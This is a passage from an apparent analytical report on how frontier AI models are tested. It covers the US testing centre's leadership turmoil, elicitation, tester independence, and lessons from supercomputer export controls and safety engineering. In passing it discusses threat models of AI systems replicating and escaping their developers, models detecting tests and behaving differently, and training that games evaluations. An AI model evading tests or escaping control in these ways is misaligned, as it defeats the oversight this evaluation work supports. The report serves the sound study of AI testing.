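The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became director in April and reportedly lost the job after four days. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic.

The reports do not explain why that mattered. A director who has recently left a company may find it hard to judge its models impartially, and observers may doubt the director's judgment even if it is impartial. The administration had also been in an open dispute with Anthropic since February. Either could have led to the removal, and neither implies that an AI researcher was unsuited to running the centre.

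Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had spent most of his career managing government research. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research and the White House science office, where Fall was assistant director for defence programmes. He directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science, then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

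Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios's *Scoop* reports that a Commerce Department official said the appointment had always been temporary. The official had an interest in making a second quick departure look orderly, but the account is plausible because Fall came from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary. In October he joined the think tank CSIS (2026). His departure is weak evidence about government scientists in general, as Burns's is about AI researchers.

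Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, according to NIST (2026), so the centre's third leader came from neither an AI company nor the weapons field. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in early November that the centre still had none and the head of NIST was filling in.

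Raman therefore formally leads the centre, but it is less clear who directs its work. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

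### Who does each part of a test

A capability evaluation involves at least four jobs: describing the attacker, building a task, getting the model's best performance and judging the result. In a small organisation, the same few people may do all four.

Older professions are best prepared for the first job because military planners and intelligence analysts have long described who might attack, how and with what resources. At the US centre, NIST's cyber specialist is responsible for making sure that test scenarios reflect attacks that matter to national security, and its lead biologist for building a network of scientists and security officials to decide which biological abilities need measuring. Developers also write threat models into their safety policies.

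Autonomous replication was different because no government department had specialists in AI systems that escape from their developers, so Barnes and her colleagues had to write the threat model themselves. They could consult a hacker about stealing a model's weights or a fraud investigator about opening a bank account, but neither would normally have thought about a program that did both to keep itself running.

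Building a task usually takes people from at least two professions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test with practising virologists. Gryphon Scientific played a similar part in OpenAI's biological trial, and SpecterOps in the UK institute's cyber ranges. The specialists knew what would be difficult in real life, and software engineers then had to turn that knowledge into tasks a model could attempt repeatedly.

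Tests can go wrong when subject experts and engineers don't understand each other's work. A virologist may write a question that is hard for people because it requires a rare fact, which a model can recall immediately. An engineer may build a network that is technically correct but arranged in a way no company would use. Designing tests is easier for cyber specialists than for biologists because the task and the test both take place on a computer.

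Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, had no obvious precedent in another profession. School examiners also try to find out what someone can do, but they assume that the candidate understands the instructions and wants a good mark. Penetration testers do not need anyone to draw out a hidden ability. AI researchers therefore learned elicitation by working with models. It now includes writing the software that lets a model use tools, deciding how much text the model may produce, and sometimes training it further on the kind of task in the test.

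Company teams have an advantage because they can retrain a model, remove its safeguards and see versions that outsiders do not, as Barnes's team found with GPT-4. An outside tester may have better ideas about the danger and still get a lower score from the model, because the company's staff are better at using it.

By design, participants in uplift trials have to elicit the model's capabilities themselves, even if they are bad at it, because a real attacker might be just as unskilled. A test of the most a model can do therefore needs different testers from a test of what a novice can do with it.

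Who judges the results depends on the task. A computer can check whether a model has found the hidden string in a capture-the-flag puzzle. Experts have to grade written plans, and someone who understands experiments has to keep them from knowing which plans came from people who had access to a model. People with security clearances have to grade answers about nuclear weapons, and they may be unable to explain their grades to the developer.

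After a model is tested, someone has to decide what the scores mean for the public. NIST expects its more senior cyber specialists to explain the "so what" of technical findings to government leaders. Companies have to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Weapons analysts are used to drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence, and drug regulators to weighing benefits against harm. But neither group has had to decide how an assistant used for schoolwork and programming should respond to questions about viruses, with a new version due in a few months.

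### Outside experts and contractors

AI companies do not employ enough specialists to cover every danger they test for. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4, and in September 2023 it opened a standing red-team network that specialists could apply to join. Such a network lets a company consult a chemist for a few hours without hiring one permanently. The company also decides which experts take part, what they see and how long they spend testing.

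A test can involve only a few experts. Three gave Anthropic feedback on Mythos 5.1 and chemical weapons, and in a group that small, one unusually cautious or unimpressed expert can change the overall impression. Adding a fourth is difficult if the work requires rare knowledge, a security check and several free days before a release.

The testers outside the AI companies come from different fields. RAND has a long history in defence research, METR grew out of AI safety research, and Irregular is a security company. SecureBio and Gryphon worked on biological dangers before they turned to AI, which they did because models began to answer questions about those dangers.

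The UK institute has mixed these backgrounds from the start. Oliver Ilott came from the civil service, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI before taking a senior job at the institute. The institute has about eight times the money of the US centre, so it can also do more of the work in house.

### Access and independence

A tester needs the developer's help to begin testing an unreleased AI model, which exists only on the developer's computers, whereas a car-safety agency can buy a car and crash it. The US centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, and NIST describes the results as driving "voluntary product improvements". Developers frequently, but apparently not always, give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards.

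Researchers can avoid asking permission by testing products that anyone can buy, as RAND did when it gave hacking puzzles to Claude Code. But they have to wait until the model is on sale, when the results can no longer affect its release, and they have to work with whatever safeguards the company has left on. The laboratory trial in Cambridge avoided some of those safeguards, but an industry body helped pay for it. Testers who want deeper access usually have to accept closer ties with the companies.

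Payment can also give testers a reason to please a developer. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still has a reason to please developers, since a company could stop giving access. A security firm that sells evaluations has a stronger interest in keeping its clients. Penetration testers have worked for paying clients for decades, and this generally suits both sides because the client wants to find flaws before criminals do. An AI developer also wants to know about dangers, but a bad result may delay a product it has spent a great deal of money on.

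The same concern applies to government testers' personal finances. NIST requires recruits to file a confidential financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. A recruit from an AI company would have to declare a large shareholding in it. The rule can reveal a conflict of interest, but it does not fix the shortage of people who have learned to test advanced models outside AI companies.

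The centre's duties may also conflict. It is the industry's main point of contact with the government for testing, and it tracks how American AI compares with foreign competitors. A critical report on an American model could help the public but embarrass the companies whose cooperation the centre needs. NIST regards independent measurement as essential to understanding these models, but the centre's new closeness to the White House has raised doubts about its political independence. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the centre would gain influence and perhaps money.

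Outsiders have less evidence to settle that argument because the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some secrecy is unavoidable when a test uses classified information, but that cannot explain withholding the results of every test, since the centre earlier published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

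The administration has meanwhile turned to auditors. AI companies signed a voluntary agreement to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems worked as the designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such an assessment would cover a model that hacks into another company during a test, but it might not cover one that works as intended and gives useful help to someone making a weapon.

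Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to check their work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he also said officials would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves. Financial auditors already work for the companies they examine, but they have common accounting rules and professional qualifications. AI auditors would have to hire from the same small pool of researchers and cleared specialists as everyone else, and they would need developers to give them access.

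## Whether general-purpose models need different methods

AI auditors, like the testers before them, will have to decide how far to rely on methods developed for weapons and computer networks. Many AI researchers think general-purpose models need their own methods. Nobody can list everything such a model can do, it might contribute to many kinds of harm, its abilities can change after a test, and a poor score may only show that the testers used it badly. Shevlane and colleagues made all four points in 2023. Critics argue that AI testers adopted the vocabulary of older professions but not their standards.

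### The argument from generality

No specification lists what a general-purpose model can do, so testers have to guess which harms to look for, and any harm they don't think of goes untested. Shevlane and colleagues warned that it is hard to foresee every route to disaster, partly because a very capable model might find routes of its own.

A single general-purpose model also needs many tests. Shevlane and colleagues expected the greatest dangers to come from several abilities combined. They listed nine abilities, which form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. If the model lacks one ability in a combination, a user can supply it or hire someone who has it. More tests mean more chances to miss something. If a model had all nine abilities and each test had an independent 5% chance of missing the ability it tested for, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

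Test results can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Users discover new ways to prompt it, and developers connect it to new tools, which may include other models that did not exist during testing. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted developers to test models with and without such additions, and to repeat the tests after any update that might increase the risk. They also wanted tests throughout training, because once a model has been trained to behave safely, its answers may reveal little about its underlying abilities.

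Researchers had not solved these problems by 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful ability. According to the paper, testing is difficult because models have a broad range of abilities and those abilities depend heavily on context.

AI companies have had to make decisions despite this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, and may behave differently when they detect a test.

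### What a poor score shows

How reassuring a poor score is depends on the quality of the elicitation. Suppose that testers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that any model without the ability scores poorly. If their methods would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a poor score reduces the chance that the model has it to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

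If their methods would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to about 11%. If they would reveal it one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%. The published score could be the same in all three cases.

METR found that results on some tasks for AI agents varied much more with the elicitation than with the version of the model, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI. When two papers test different models, the difference in their results may therefore mostly reflect the research teams' skill. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, observed that better prompting and tools often let models succeed at tasks they otherwise fail, so academic papers can understate what models can do. *Frontier Lag* suggests that slow publication, limited access to models and incomplete reporting may all contribute.

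The argument about elicitation goes too far if it lets testers blame every poor score on weak elicitation, because then no result would count as evidence of safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

Testers can avoid an endless search by comparing their efforts with what a plausible attacker could manage. If a skilled team spends weeks on a model and gets nothing useful from it, a lone novice probably won't either, but a government might. Developers do not always make this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 50% on this point. The developer listed prompting, further training and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but did not show that its efforts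 would match an attacker's.

### What security testers already face

Penetration testers have long known that failing to find a flaw does little to prove a system is secure. The Air Force's testers made this point about the Multics operating system in 1974, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes it about red-teaming AI models. A low score on a capability test gives the same false reassurance if the testers did too little to elicit the capability.

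Security specialists work without proof that a system is secure. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025). Their paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, recommends the same aim for AI, with repeated rounds of attack and repair. Company networks also change after a test, and some security teams now use automated tools that test them continuously, as Majumdar and colleagues describe.

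If a developer trains a model to pass particular tests, whether by accident or on purpose, the model's scores no longer show how dangerous it is. Shevlane and colleagues compared doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, an earlier case of cheating on tests, and suggested keeping some tests private.

The comparison works less well for the first two claims. A company that orders a penetration test can usually list its systems and say what it wants to protect, so the testers know what would count as a break-in before they look for flaws. Someone testing a general-purpose model first has to decide what would count as harm.

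The results are also harder to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a security flaw is usually easy to reproduce, explain and rank by severity. When a model gives a harmful answer, testers may not know why it gave that answer, how often the same prompt would produce it or which other prompts would produce it.

### Supercomputers and the weapons they could help design

American officials faced a similar problem with general-purpose computers. A supercomputer could forecast the weather, design an aircraft or simulate a nuclear explosion, and its maker could not know which of these a foreign buyer would use it for. The government required special licences and safeguards for exports of computers above a certain speed, which it set at 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops) in 1991 and raised to 1,500 Mtops in 1994. Computer makers complained that the rules could not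 keep up with their products.

The Commerce and Defense departments then sponsored a study of where the threshold should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argued that controls made sense only if some important military work required a powerful computer, some hostile country was capable of doing that work, and governments could control who got the machines.

To test the first condition, the researchers reviewed about 700 uses of powerful computers in the US Defense Department. They interviewed the engineers behind a small fraction of these and asked how little computing power would have been enough. The engineers found this hard to answer because they were used to wanting more power. Their computers could be far more powerful than the work required. Lockheed had designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a computer rated at 189 Mtops, but its senior scientists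 estimated that one rated at 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough.

The researchers looked for a threshold between two limits. The lower limit was the speed of machines already so common that nobody could control their sale, which they put at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. The upper limit was the lowest speed needed for military work that those machines could not do. One group of research uses started at about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. A threshold just below 7,000 would therefore keep controls on the machines needed for all of this work. But the researchers expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, so that threshold would last two years at most. They recommended reviewing both limits at least once a year.

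Goodman and colleagues also rejected the common belief that designing a nuclear weapon took enormous computing power, which officials had used partly to justify the controls. They wrote that this "is not and never was true" and that a personal computer was enough for a basic design. More advanced designs needed both faster machines and data from nuclear tests, and without that data no available computer was likely to be enough.

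The study influenced the decision to relax the controls in January 1996, but Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found serious weaknesses in it. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the researchers had not shown with evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and they had described only American military uses, although the government had asked them to assess what countries of concern could do with the computers. The lead researcher said the government did not have enough data for that assessment. The government changed the rules anyway, without assessing the threat itself.

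India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998. A later Energy Department study concluded that both countries might now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops, because they had test data to go with them. The same computer could therefore be more dangerous after the tests than before, although nobody had altered it. AI evaluators face this problem when a model stays the same but its users gain new tools or skills.

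Export officials also faced a version of the elicitation problem. Better software gradually reduced the computing power needed for a given task, so an old machine could do more than when it was new. Buyers could also add processors without telling the manufacturer. In 1998 the study discussed a proposal to judge each machine by the highest performance it could reach instead of its performance when sold. AI evaluators have the same reason to test a model with the best tools an attacker might give it.

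They also share the weakness of relying on one number. Goodman and colleagues found Mtops too crude to separate machines of similar power, because real performance depended on the task and the software. For work such as military communications, the connections between computers could matter more than any one computer's speed. CISAC's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls could still work, but much less well than before. It was increasingly hard to find military work that met all three conditions.

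This history counts against the claim that nobody had assessed a general-purpose technology for its dangerous uses. It supports the narrower claim that AI evaluators, unlike the officials who assessed supercomputers, have to discover the technology's abilities before they can relate them to weapons. Those officials could calculate a computer's speed from its hardware, and engineers could tell them which programs the military ran. Because a supercomputer ran only the programs that people gave it, nobody had to test it for knowledge of bomb design.

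### Aircraft, reactors and "general" safety

Some specialists in safety engineering think it is a mistake to test a general-purpose model in the abstract. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean redefining established terms while keeping the authority those terms carried.

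In safety engineering, a system is safe if it will not harm people, the environment or important assets when someone uses it for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific aircraft design under specific rules rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a test of "general" safety would have no end, because the possible hazards depend on the use.

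They think AI developers have lost the meaning that "safety case" has in safety engineering, where it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. Someone else decides how much risk is acceptable before the argument is made. Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by referring to a target "set based on a safety case". Other AI developers promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the term or say how small the chance must be.

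Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime bomb project who later studied the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year per 10,000 people. He thought that technical experts should estimate the risk and that society should decide how much to accept. AI developers do both when they write their own thresholds. The borrowed terms make this harder to notice, because an official responsible for a weapons system may see "safety case" and assume that the developer has met the usual military standard.

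Shevlane and colleagues had answered part of this criticism two years earlier. They wanted developers to assess both the model and the setting, because a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could cause harm even in a setting that seemed low-risk. An airline flies an aircraft for the purpose its certificate covers, but people who want a weapon will not keep to the uses a developer has approved. Khlaaf and Myers West respond that misuse is nothing new, citing nuclear proliferation and software crime. But proliferation is a poor example for their side, because the officials who tried to prevent it assessed what a technology would let other people do, as they did with supercomputers.

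The criticism is stronger where armed forces want to use a model themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West object that a US Defense Department task force assessed models for military use by their general capabilities. A high score on a set of puzzles does not show that a model can reliably pick out a target in bad weather. To show that, the armed forces need the kind of test safety engineers recommend, with a defined task and a stated limit on failures.

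Engineers grade safety equipment by how often it fails when needed, and the strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, they would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An AI evaluator who saw no harmful result in ten trials could rule out, with the same confidence, only rates above about 26%. Even thousands of trials would not establish how often an attacker would get a harmful result, because an attacker does not choose prompts at random.

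Part of this dispute is about words. If AI developers stopped calling their documents safety cases, they would remove one source of confusion, but they would still lack a figure for the risk, an agreed limit to compare it with and evidence that the model stays below that limit. The two sides appear closer than their language suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that established methods cannot give confident assurances about a model's worst-case risks, and proposes improving the tests, perhaps within months. Khlaaf and Myers West want society to agree on limits for acceptable risk first, and developers to show that each use stays within those limits.

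### What AI testers mean by red-teaming

The word "red-teaming" has caused a similar argument. In December 2024 CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. CSET reports that terms from cybersecurity and software testing did not fit AI models well. The participants agreed that there were no established best practices, and it was unclear what it would mean to "break" a model. People also used "red-teaming" to mean both attacking a model's safeguards and trying to measure its abilities.

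Mistaking a model's refusals for ignorance can hide a danger. Suppose a model gives useful answers to 2 of 100 dangerous questions. It may know very little, or it may know a great deal and usually refuse. In the second case, anyone who gets past the safeguards gains a capable assistant. CSET suggests that testers who want to measure safeguards also test a version of the model without them. If that version gives useful answers to 80 questions, the safeguards are blocking most of the useful answers, and if it gives only 3, they are hardly needed.

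CSET also warns that people take "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe. Red-teaming a model doesn't make it safer, just as red-teaming in cybersecurity measures security without improving it. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, and testers could end it by saying whether they are measuring an ability, a safeguard or both.

Majumdar and colleagues make the more serious complaint that red-teaming has become too narrow. They describe it as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before development. The red team would first question whether a project needs AI and consider who might exploit the result. It would then examine the design, the data and every later stage until the system is retired. Its members would include lawyers, managers and specialists in the field where the system will be used. Most AI red teams instead receive a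 finished model and look for prompts that make it misbehave.

This is a good description of what a hospital should do before it buys a chatbot. It is harder to apply to a company that trains a general-purpose model, because the first stage depends on someone having a particular problem to solve. The company can still examine its own plans, staff and security this way, but neither a red team that meets at the start of the project nor the later testers can foresee every use.

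Microsoft's red team, set up in 2018, offers a partial answer. It had tested more than 100 AI products in over 80 operations by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks on whole products as well as on the models inside them. In one operation, the team found a flaw that it would have missed if it had tested only the model. A video-processing service used outdated ordinary software, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file.

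Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, which means giving models a fixed set of questions or tasks and comparing their scores. A benchmark can measure only the kinds of harm its designers had in mind. When a new model can do something earlier ones could not, a red team explores what might go wrong and helps define new kinds of harm. Other researchers can then turn its findings into a benchmark. In one case, the team connected a model to software that recognised and produced speech, and showed that the combination could hold a spoken conversation designed to scam someone.

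This distinction is useful because it gives red teams a task that arises from the models' generality, which is to look for harms that nobody has listed. Benchmarks then track those harms from one model to the next, so expert judgment and fixed tests complement each other. But Bullwinkel and colleagues list how to probe for dangerous abilities such as persuasion, deception and replication as an open question.

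The Microsoft account does not refute Majumdar and colleagues either. In it, staff describe their own company's practice, whereas Majumdar and colleagues were criticising the whole field. The review of 99 papers on AI red teams supports their criticism, since none of the papers reported the preliminary stages of a cyber engagement. But the review covers only published work, and CSET notes that companies keep many details of their testing private. More disclosure would help to show how narrow the practice is.

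Researchers also disagree about what evidence can show how a model affects people outside a test. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reality Check* that benchmarks measure a model's immediate output and cannot show its later effects on people and institutions. A benchmark can measure how often a model gives the right answer, but finding out whether the model improves people's work requires studying the workplace. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests, in which researchers observe ordinary people using AI in realistic conditions.

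That advice is hard to follow for dangerous abilities. Schwartz and colleagues write mainly about schools, finance, healthcare and employment, where researchers can watch what happens and correct mistakes. Nobody can ethically run a field test of whether a model leads to more biological attacks. Evaluators have to use substitutes, such as trials with harmless organisms and comparison groups, or tasks that cover separate parts of replication. They have little data on how well these substitutes predict real harm. They have a better chance of finding out for hacking, because criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in real attacks, according to Bengio and colleagues. Investigators could compare the results of those attacks with the same models' results on a cyber range.
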